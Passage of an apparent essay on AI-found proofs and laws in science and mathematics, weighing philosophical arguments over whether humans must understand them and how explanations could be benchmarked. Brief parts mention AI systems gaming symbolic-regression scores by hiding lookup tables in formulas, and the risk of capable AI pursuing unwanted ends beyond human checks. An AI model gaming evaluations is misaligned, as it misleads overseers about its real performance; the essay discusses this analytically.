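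Many of the other results were less certain. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42 per cent had a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Less than two weeks after the release, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. It says, roughly, that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time, so at a random moment they are much less focused than in the worst case. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the proof relies on a new auxiliary differential equation, and that OpenAI had the proof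 on 18 October and the Lean version the next day. People therefore had hardly any time to understand the proof before it was machine-checked.

### How people explained the 3SUM algorithm

Another result from the same month shows what people can add to a proof that a model has found. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent. Anthropic's Claude found an algorithm that does. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, write that they then "worked to understand, simplify, strengthen, and extend" it. Their version takes about n^1.9992 steps, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

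The saving is tiny, but they fully explain how the algorithm works. Earlier researchers had shown that a fast way to compute selected entries of the product of two matrices would give a fast way to solve 3SUM. The new algorithm uses Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for computing the whole product quickly, but skips every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries. This works because Coppersmith's method is based on an identity from Arnold Schönhage that has special properties. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried the same idea with other identities and failed. Other researchers can therefore learn from their paper which properties matter and why similar attempts failed.

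Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, made the argument simpler still, nine days after the first paper's date. Suppose a wanted entry is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then, for any values of the x's and y's,

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

where j runs from 1 to 3. This replaces two multiplications with seven, which looks like a bad trade. But the x's and y's are free, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that many entries share the six products in the sum. Only the last product belongs to a single entry. The number of shared products is 6/k times the number of entries in the table, where k can be as large as one likes.

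With k = 600, for example, there are 10 shared products for every 1,000 entries. If 100 of those entries are wanted, the ordinary method needs 200 multiplications. The new one needs 110, of which 100 are for the wanted entries and 10 are shared. The full algorithm applies the rule repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, so the savings build up. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the identity by multiplying it out.

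Karingula and Lovett accepted a smaller improvement in speed for a simpler proof, a choice that a contest scored on speed would discourage. A swarm of AI agents explored possible simplifications, and the two of them worked on the proof and the writing with ChatGPT and Codex. People can therefore use AI to explain results as well as to find them, as long as somebody asks for an explanation.

### How mathematicians responded

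On 2 June 2026, before the October results, sixteen researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people signed it. It describes proofs as giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. Alper and colleagues warn that researchers may start to pick questions because they suit automation, and that the field could permanently lose some of its broader understanding. They also suggest that mathematical organisations require people to describe the central arguments of proofs found by automated tools.

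Specialists' complaints about particular papers often concerned explanation. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a proof that spends pages on routine preparation, then introduces its one important idea as if it were obvious. There is a Lean proof, but Yuen writes that it "doesn't give me any understanding".

Others objected to how OpenAI treated earlier work. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* points to a passage that closely resembles one in an uncited paper from a decade earlier. Missing citations are unfair to the people who had the ideas, and they make a proof harder to understand because readers can't look up how an idea worked in its original setting. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced a result on the equations of fluid motion in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster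 publicly questioned whether the company had followed a direction it learned about from his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.

OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. In its statement of 6 October, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised better citations and exposition, and money for workshops on understanding major AI results. In its statement of 26 October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to turn the data into understanding. It is fair to call the manuscripts raw data, but this arrangement leaves other people to do most of the explaining of theorems that OpenAI announces.

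One group of shepherds is working on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Two of the group's leaders, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane. The refutation has a Lean proof, but according to 张, they and Ryan Williams wrote that their involvement did not certify it. They added that other people must be able to reconstruct the result, question it and build on it. The physicist David Gross chairs another group, on quantum field theory. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes that group's purpose as "to interpret an AI result".

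### Which proofs people have digested

Mathematicians have already come to understand a few of the AI proofs. The Komlós conjecture says that, given any number of vectors of length at most 1, one can put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that every coordinate of the total stays below a fixed constant. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what happened after an AI research agent called Odin proved it. The first proof was technical and gave a constant of about 7.5, which a further AI-assisted proof lowered to about 6.9. Mathematicians then found they could drop much of the technical machinery if they didn't care about the constant. Afonso Bandeira wrote up a simplified version, and Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof. Nikhil Bansal explained a third, algorithmic proof and how it differed from earlier attempts.

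In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

These cases show that people can digest an AI proof quickly, but they are probably among the easier ones. The 3SUM algorithm builds on a 1982 method that experts knew well. In November, Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct its ideas. There is less evidence about teaching, because the simplified proofs and blog posts are for researchers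 and most of the results are too recent to have reached textbooks.

Before AI wrote any proofs, mathematicians already relied on some that no single person understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages. When the startup Axiom Math put the proof into Lean in 2026, it found 96 minor errors in 47 papers. But different people had understood different parts, so someone with a question could ask one of them, whereas there may be nobody to ask about a new machine proof.

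### What people still need an explanation for

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Mathematicians already knew that local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, in every dimension. Once Lean had accepted the proof of local smoothing, the Kakeya conjecture was settled too. The speed-up for 3SUM likewise led to faster ways of finding shortest paths and comparing tree-shaped data, through connections that researchers had originally built to show that these problems were hard.

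Adapting a proof's method to a different problem, however, requires knowing which parts of the method are essential. Karingula and Lovett, for instance, could ask whether simpler multiplication rules would give similar savings because they knew what their own rule had to achieve. This is a good reason for people to want explanations now, but it will weaken if AI systems become better at reusing one another's methods and people do less of the adapting themselves.

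Teaching is a more durable reason to explain proofs. Somebody has to judge whether a formal statement captures the intended question, and which questions are worth asking. Mathematicians learn to do both largely by working through proofs they can follow. They can learn this without following every proof, so teaching is a reason to explain the important ones well, but not to insist on an explanation of every result before using it.

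The remaining reason, which is Thurston's, is that understanding is worth having for its own sake. Better AI can't weaken this reason, because it never depended on people being the best at finding proofs. People who only want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true won't find it persuasive. But many mathematicians want to know why the primes behave as they do, and a machine-checked proof that nobody can yet explain leaves that question open.

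## The case for making explanation a main goal, and the objections

Boge asks why anyone would want to explain a model that already works, and mentions a conference where the audience had to imagine needing a tumour removed. They could choose a human surgeon, with a 15 per cent chance of dying, or a robot, with a 2 per cent chance. Nobody knew how the robot worked, and they could ask no questions. All but one chose the human. If 100 patients did the same, about 13 more would die than if they had all chosen the robot. Boge argues that the ultimate aim in a hospital is something like saving lives, so explaining the robot is useful mainly because it might persuade patients to accept the safer operation.

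Boge thinks the ultimate aim of science is to understand phenomena, but scientists don't always act as if it were. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, points to AlphaFold's nearly 50,000 citations and its Nobel Prize as signs that scientists "valued the result, not the process". This is fair evidence about one tool, but weaker evidence about what scientists ultimately want, because many of them, like the biologists who studied fertilisation, used AlphaFold's structures to explain something else. Citations and prizes also don't settle what scientists should aim for.

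Heidari and Mohseni give the fullest argument for making explanation a main goal. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", in the service of human ends and values. The community must be able to explain and challenge its findings, continue its work without depending on one particular AI system, and pass these abilities on to new members, though no single person has to understand everything. Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so better models would not undermine their case.

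They give three reasons why understanding matters: it is valuable in itself, it lets a community anticipate and correct failures, and it lets a society decide together what to do. Defenders of explanation often also say that explanations carry over to new conditions, and this is the easiest of the four claims to test.

### Using results in new conditions

This argument has three premises. Scientists want to use their results in conditions that differ from those in their data. Accurate models can rely on patterns that hold only in the conditions the data came from. An explanation shows which conditions a result depends on.

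Scientists clearly want to know about cases nobody has observed, such as a molecule that hasn't been made or a hotter planet. There is good evidence that accurate models can fail in such cases. The orbit transformer predicted positions almost perfectly but did badly on forces, and co-folding models kept putting ATP into binding sites that could no longer hold it.

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, cite a medical example that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In a set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because doctors had usually sent the asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records would learn that asthma lowers the risk of death, and its predictions would be right for patients who got the usual care. But if the hospital used the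 model to decide who could safely go home, it would send home people who needed intensive care to survive. A doctor who knows why the asthmatic patients did well can foresee this mistake.

It is less certain that an explanation shows where a result will stop holding. Newton's law of gravity works for nearly everything in the solar system, but nothing in the law indicated that it would be slightly wrong about Mercury. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns a little faster than the law predicts, and nobody could explain why until Einstein did in 1915. The law was useful for noticing the failure, though only after it had happened, because astronomers could calculate how much of the turning came from the other planets and see that some was left over.

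Scientists can often do without an explanation if they test a model in the new conditions or train it on more varied data. Forecasters can compare a weather model's predictions with the actual weather every day, so they would soon notice if the model began to fail. But to collect the missing data on asthma, a hospital would have to withhold intensive care from people who need it, and nobody can collect data on the climate of 2100. Explanation matters most for problems like these, where testing a prediction is dangerous, slow or impossible.

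### Finding and correcting errors

Heidari and Mohseni argue that a society that can act on the world but no longer understands it cannot recognise or correct its own mistakes. As stated, this is too strong, because people can recognise a failure and stop it just by keeping track of what happens. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in 1957, and by 1961 doctors had linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Companies withdrew it although nobody knew how it caused the damage, and researchers did not identify the protein responsible until 2010.

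But by then the drug had harmed more than 10,000 children. Now that biologists know much more about the mechanism, chemists can check whether a related drug is likely to have the same effect before anyone takes it. An explanation therefore helps more with preventing and repairing failures than with noticing them.

Heidari and Mohseni add that people need a way to check AI systems that doesn't depend entirely on those systems. If one system both does the research and reviews it, a mistaken assumption can go unnoticed at both stages. A system's past accuracy also doesn't show that it will stay accurate in new areas or that it pursues the goals people want. They say some humans need to understand the work until people can independently confirm the system's accuracy in new areas and its goals.

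A critic could rightly answer that, for questions with a clear test, an independent check doesn't require understanding, because a clinical trial or a proof checker is also independent of the AI system. But a trial measures only the outcomes that someone thought to include, and choosing them takes some idea of how the treatment might go wrong.

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) lists other uses for a theory that people can read: thinking of new hypotheses by analogy, connecting results across fields, and knowing when the theory breaks down. Jeannot compares opaque theories to chess engines, whose moves grandmasters can't always explain but trust because the engines win. But a scientific theory can be harder to test than a chess engine, because a chess game ends within hours in a result that nobody disputes, whereas a wrong theory of ageing might take decades to be found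 out.

Explanations protect people from error only if they really understand them, and people can be wrong about that. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three ways in which scientists who trust AI tools may think they understand more than they do:

- In the illusion of explanatory depth, they believe they understand something more deeply than they do. For example, a team with an accurate model of a disease may think it understands the disease.
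- In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- In the illusion of objectivity, they believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or covers every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

Messeri and Crockett fear that these illusions would stop scientists from noticing that one approach had taken over their field, and that science would enter a phase where "we produce more but understand less". They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective and when their workload was heavy, conditions that apply to much research. But their paper is a warning and doesn't measure how often scientists have these illusions. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a slightly narrower range of topics, which fits the illusion of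 breadth but doesn't show that scientists misjudge that range.

Messeri and Crockett expect the problem to outlast improvements in AI, because a more sophisticated tool gives people more reason to trust it without giving them more understanding. Their argument seems right about depth but less clearly right about breadth, since Heidari and Mohseni point out that a more capable system could deliberately vary its assumptions and methods. The warning also applies to methods for explaining models, because a scientist who mistakes a SHAP plot for a mechanism has an illusion of depth that a prediction alone might not have caused.

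### When opacity does little harm

Some philosophers think the opacity of models matters less than this suggests. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that critics have overlooked how scientists use opaque models. Duede relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. Scientists can safely take an idea from an opaque model if they then justify it by other means.

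One of Duede's examples is a theorem about knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians can describe a knot by its geometry or by its algebra, and some had imagined that the two were connected. In work published in 2021, researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric ones. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing, so there was probably a connection.

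The researchers then measured which inputs affected the network's predictions most, and three stood out. From these, the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and made a conjecture about how it relates to the signature. They found counterexamples, revised the conjecture, and proved that some constant c makes the following true for every knot K in a large class called hyperbolic knots:

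|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, and vol and inj are two measures of the knot's geometry. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would be valid even if the network had been wrong about most knots.

Duede's other example is predicting where aftershocks will occur after an earthquake. The best existing theory scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a neural network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not thought these three quantities were relevant. Duede concludes that the network led scientists to a better theory.

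This example is weaker than the one about knots. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers predicted the aftershocks as well as the network, which had 13,451. The network did show that the old theory could be improved, but a much simpler model could have shown this too.

Duede's main argument is sound, and it fits the antibiotic and fertilisation studies. But Duede defends opaque models as a route to justified findings, including explanations, and gives no reason to stop at predictions. Duede also agrees that opacity is a problem when the model's output is itself the finding, as in a medical diagnosis, because accuracy on held-out data is usually not enough to justify a finding by the field's standards.

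Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, goes further and argues that an opaque model can provide understanding. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She starts from a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling, who put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule allowed each coin to have mostly neighbours of the other kind.

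Readers can learn from Schelling's model of segregation without knowing whether he used coins or a computer. But he lacked evidence that people really move house for the reasons the model assumes. Until researchers gathered that evidence years later, the model showed only how segregation could arise.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so they can learn from the network's classifications. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but it seems to rely partly on which tests doctors ordered, which doesn't show why people fall ill.

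The remaining network predicted from dating-site photographs which of two people was gay. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its designers took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences sexual orientation. But the network relied partly on grooming and photographic style, which those hormones don't explain.

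Räz and Beisbart agree that the link to the world matters, but deny that opacity is harmless. Schelling chose his rule and could reason about it, but a network learns its own rules, and usually nobody knows what they are. They think Sullivan is right only about weaker kinds of understanding, such as knowing that two things are correlated or having a promising lead. To explain a phenomenon with a network, scientists have to know why its predictions are correct, because it may have relied on something like the asthma pattern.

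Räz and Beisbart also argue that link uncertainty and opacity can't be neatly separated. The dating-site network supports their view, since knowing which features it used shows how weak its link to hormones was. Sullivan has since moved some way towards this position. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that when mistakes would be more serious, scientists need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency.

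### Depending on experts and on machines

Scientists already rely on a great deal that they can't check. A biologist who uses a protein structure from X-ray crystallography usually couldn't redo the analysis behind it. If that is acceptable, relying on an opaque model may be acceptable too.

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) explains why philosophers have seen a difference. On a widely held view, scientists who depend on each other's work need to trust each other, and they can trust only people who are accountable for what they do. A network isn't accountable, and nobody understands everything it learned in training.

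Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies, using AlphaFold 2 as an example, that scientists need an opaque system to be reliable but don't need to trust it. Tests must have established that the system is reliable in a given context, and the people who did the testing must be trustworthy. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) likewise counts AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge, even though the program doesn't reveal the principles behind its success.

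Whether a model's test results apply to a new case depends on what counts as the same context. For example, co-folding models are far less accurate on novel poses than on a popular benchmark. A chemist who wants to rely on the benchmark score has to judge whether a new molecule is similar enough to the benchmark molecules in the ways that affect the model's accuracy. The chemist can't settle that by running more tests on the benchmark molecules, but might by learning something about why the model succeeds.

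Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they consider understanding a separate aim. A biologist who relies on a crystallographer can ask them about the analysis, but there may be nobody to ask about a model's output or a new machine proof. Duede argues in another paper that the reasons for believing a deep network to be reliable don't reduce to those for believing an instrument or an expert. Engineers can explain how a thermometer works, and an expert can defend a conclusion, but an opaque network usually comes with no such explanation or defense.

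So Ortmann is probably right that scientists can use well-tested models without understanding them. Whether scientists should still try to understand the models, or the phenomena the models predict, depends on what understanding is worth.

### Whether understanding is worth the delay

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that gives correct answers but no reasons, like the one in Krenn and colleagues' thought experiment. They think a world that relied on it would have lost something science exists to provide.

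This argument works only if understanding is more than having correct answers, is worth having for its own sake, and is worth its cost. The lithium example showed that it is more than having correct answers. No experiment could show that it is worth having for its own sake, but many people think so, and governments pay for astronomy partly for that reason. Whether it is worth its cost is harder to settle.

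If a treatment works in trials, Heidari and Mohseni would let patients have it while researchers try to explain it. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and AI finds a drug that would save half of them. If patients had to wait three years for researchers to learn how the drug works, 15,000 people would die whom it could have saved, and the value of understanding could hardly justify that. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way.

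Anaesthesia also shows when people can manage without knowing the mechanism. An anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient is responding and can adjust the dose. A team that releases a genetically altered mosquito into the wild may not learn the full effects for years, and can't easily undo the release.

Letting patients have the treatment at once answers most of the objection. But explaining a drug that already works still takes money and people that could go towards finding the next one. Heidari and Mohseni concede this and say that the value of understanding justifies using money and people this way, but they don't say how much of either. A funder could accept their whole argument and spend either 5 or 50 per cent of its budget on explanation.

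They also allow an exception for emergencies in which the research can't wait for people to understand it. AI could then investigate and interpret alone, on four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process, the researchers must disclose what they did, and explaining the results must take priority afterwards.

### Contesting what nobody can explain

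In *After science* (2025), Evans and Duede argue that people's ability to control nature is starting to outpace their understanding of it, and that control sometimes seems possible without any understanding. In the past, people developed new methods because they wanted to understand nature, and greater control often followed. They worry that if whole areas of science deliver control without understanding, scientists may become less curious and less engaged.

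Heidari and Mohseni conclude that a society with control but no understanding doesn't really govern itself. They argue that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and that people can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

People can contest things they can't explain, though. Residents who know no hydrology can still oppose a dam because it would flood their homes. Explanation matters more when people disagree about why something happened. Boge discusses a hypothetical hiring system that ranks a Black woman last. An auditor could check whether the system discriminates in general by comparing how it ranks Black and white applicants with similar records. But to show that this woman lost the job because of her race, and to hold someone responsible, people would need to know what influenced her ranking. Similarly, in science, people who don't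 know how a treatment works can accept or refuse it, but will find it hard to argue for changing one part of it.

Someone might object that a good enough AI would know what people value and could choose research questions for them. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to predicting an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. This comparison is a good reason to let people choose the questions, but it gives less support to making explanation a main goal, since people can decide which diseases matter most without knowing how any drug works.

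AI systems could also do the understanding themselves, as members of the scientific community. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue that the success of systems like AlphaFold 2 suggests that they accurately represent critical aspects of the world. The orbit transformer is a reason for caution, because its success was not a sign that it relied on the law of gravity. But future systems may well have explanations as good as any scientist's.

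Heidari and Mohseni answer that this still wouldn't be human understanding, which seems to settle the question by definition. Their better reason is that if only AI systems understood a treatment, people would have no independent grounds for disagreeing with the systems.

An AI system that could teach people what it knows would solve much of this problem, and AI already helps mathematicians read AI-generated proofs. But Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* raises the possibility that AI systems will express their findings in concepts that people don't have. In that case, even a system that was trying to explain itself might fail.

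Tools have always taken over things that scientists used to understand. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers calculate by hand what their statistical software calculates. Heidari and Mohseni see two differences with AI. When scientists stopped doing a task in the past, the knowledge usually passed to others, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers. Earlier tools also took over particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can take over the whole process, including checking the results.

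There isn't much evidence yet of how far this will go. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned a new programming library. Those who had help from AI understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at debugging, without saving a significant amount of time. The experiment tested individuals learning one skill, so it doesn't establish that a whole field would lose its understanding.

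Jeannot suggests the effect could spread through doctoral training. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a student three years, universities may train fewer students, and eventually too few people will be able to evaluate the AI's work. The hardware that replaces the students becomes obsolete in three to five years and, unlike a professor, doesn't train a successor.

### If AI becomes more reliable than people

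If AI systems became more reliable than the best scientists, in new conditions as well as familiar ones, people would need explanations much less to apply results safely. The systems might have to represent mechanisms to be that reliable, but people would not have to understand them. Ortmann's argument would become stronger, because tests could establish the systems' reliability in many more contexts. People would also have less reason to look for errors themselves, since a human reviewer might introduce more mistakes than they caught.

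But a reliable system could still pursue ends that people don't want. Heidari and Mohseni say that the argument from correcting errors would be weaker if people solved this problem and could verify that they had. Until then, independent human understanding could become more important as AI improves, because a highly capable system with the wrong aims would be more dangerous than a mediocre one. People would also need to keep some skills of their own in case a system became unavailable.

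The argument that understanding is valuable in itself still holds fully, as Thurston's version of it does in mathematics. How much effort people should put into understanding is a separate question, and AI could change the answer in either direction. If AI finds new treatments faster, diverting effort to explain an old one leads to more deaths. But AI can also reduce the effort an explanation takes, as it did when Karingula and Lovett used it to simplify the 3SUM algorithm.

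Heidari and Mohseni think the argument from self-determination would also remain as strong as it is now, but only part of it seems to. People would still be entitled to choose what science is for, and they would have to understand enough to know what they were choosing. But if they could verify that an AI system was reliable and honest, they could ask it what each option would lead to, much as a government minister asks experts now. They would need to understand the findings that bear on important public decisions, but not every result they use.

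## How an explanation could be scored

CASP gives predicted protein structures a score that rival teams accept, but no equivalent score exists for explanations of why proteins fold. Rewarding explanations would first require a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Researchers in explainable AI, which develops methods for explaining models, seldom test their explanations on people.

### How rarely researchers test explanations

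Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract containing a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team reviewed these by hand and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

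The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such a test, and a paper can report one without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would only raise the figure to 7 per cent. Some of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers didn't say how many people took part, and many relied mostly on asking participants whether they found the method explainable.

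Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its count, 77 per cent proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent included a user study, and only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. When the researchers checked 25 answers by hand, they agreed with 22, so a figure as low as 11 per cent could be quite inaccurate. They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, and 15 said they had trouble knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

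Deep learning made progress before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation methods may not improve in the same way, because they have no sign of progress as clear as deep learning's rising accuracy.

### Recovering a known law

The score most like accuracy is how often a system recovers a law the testers already know. SRBench, the standard benchmark for symbolic regression, includes 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) nearly doubled the number of methods in the benchmark and found that none was best on every dataset.

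Language models can pass this test by recalling formulas from textbooks in their training data, and can often guess the right one from the names of the variables. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 239 problems designed to prevent this. Of these, 111 rearrange a familiar equation to solve for a different variable, as if asking for the distance between two bodies given the force. The other 128 combine known terms with invented ones. GPT-4o judged whether a submitted equation had the right form, ignoring the values of constants, and agreed with human judges on 94.6 per cent of 130 problems.

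They also recorded how often all of an equation's predictions were within 10 per cent of the true values. The table compares two programs, LaSR and LLM-SR, both using the language model GPT-4o-mini.

| Problems | Score | LaSR | LLM-SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics equations | Accurate predictions | 50% | 40% |
| | Right equation | 6% | 32% |
| Materials science with invented terms | Accurate predictions | 72% | 88% |
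| | Right equation | 28% | 20% |

On both sets of problems, the program with the more accurate predictions found fewer of the right equations. The materials science set has only 25 problems, so the gap in its last row is a difference of about two problems, but the gap on the physics equations is large. No program in the study scored above 32 per cent on the physics equations.

Newer models do better on a harder test. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In one half of the benchmark, the researchers changed the structure of a published formula, usually by adding a term, and built a simulator that generates data from the altered law, with realistic noise. A model starts with no data, chooses which measurements to make, and submits a formula. GPT-6 recovered the complete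 law in 42 per cent of the problems, the best result of the 14 models tested.

The altered terms were essential to the test. In one problem, based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs, all 14 models recovered the published formula but none found the full altered law. Across the benchmark, models recovered the published part of the law 92 per cent of the time when they could recite it from memory, compared with 61 per cent when no model could. Being able to recite the published part made no difference to how often they recovered the complete law.

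The other half of the benchmark uses real data, for which nobody knows the final answer. Huang and colleagues score each formula on how well it fits new data and on how many scientific requirements it meets, such as behaving sensibly at extreme values. When they compared pairs of models that had worked on the same problem, the one with the better fit also met more requirements in 53.6 per cent of cases, counting ties as half, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that does not exist.

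Systems can still game this kind of score by hiding a lookup table or dozens of fitted constants inside something that looks like a formula. Huang and colleagues give such formulas no marks for validity, a rule that penalised GPT-6 on 0.8 per cent of problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 9.3 per cent. Scores may also depend on the choice of judge. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge on LLM-SRBench and reports single-digit scores for every method it compared, though the methods were partly different. A system can also recover a law without finding a mechanism, as with Kepler's rules.

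### Scoring what a system writes

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to score the mechanism as well. They built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. In one, a force periodically changes direction, and in others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. An AI agent places test particles, watches them move, and then submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts the particles' motion. The program is scored on its error on new particles. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation against a marking scheme that an expert wrote for that world. To pass, the agent needs an error below 10 per cent and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

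| Model | Average explanation score | Typical error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 1% | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.2% | 22% | 36% |

Wiemann and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 predicts best and Claude Opus 4.7 explains best. The explanation scores are too close to support that by themselves, since each has a margin of error of 0.03. Better evidence is that GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving after four rounds of experiments but its explanations did not, which suggests that it settled on a law early and then only adjusted the numbers in it.

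The judge and the model with the best explanations come from the same company. Wiemann and colleagues checked for favouritism and found that the judge had preferred GPT-5.5's explanations when the agents had fewer rounds. That is reassuring, but using several judges would be better. An explanation could also earn marks by mentioning many possible mechanisms, unless the marking scheme penalises wrong ones.

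Marking schemes of this kind need an expert who already knows the answer. They are good for comparing AI systems before scientists rely on them, but nobody could write one for an unexplained disease.

### Transfer and interventions

Scientists who don't know the law can still test whether an explanation works outside the data it came from. The inductive bias probe tests models in a similar way, but it is awkward as a general score because someone has to know the right state and the results depend on the probe's settings. Developers could also train for the tasks if they knew them in advance.

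A simpler test of transfer is to hold back data from a different range. Shojaee and colleagues found that the methods that recovered more of the right equations also predicted better outside their training range. But a false explanation can pass if the new range is too close to the old one. For example, the pendulum formula θ − θ³/6 would pass a test at 40 degrees after training at 30.

Predicting the effects of interventions is a stricter test, because it can separate causes from things that merely correlate with them, as with the flagpole and its shadow. Some philosophers go further and measure people's understanding by how many what-if questions they can answer correctly, and how precisely. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a benchmark of scientific understanding that Barman and colleagues based on this idea in 2024.

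*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores AI-built models by their forecasts for experimental conditions that the system has not seen. Biologists could do the same with real experiments, like those that followed AlphaFold's prediction about the sperm protein Tmem81. A laboratory could run a batch of experiments, keep the results private, and score each explanation by how well it predicts them.

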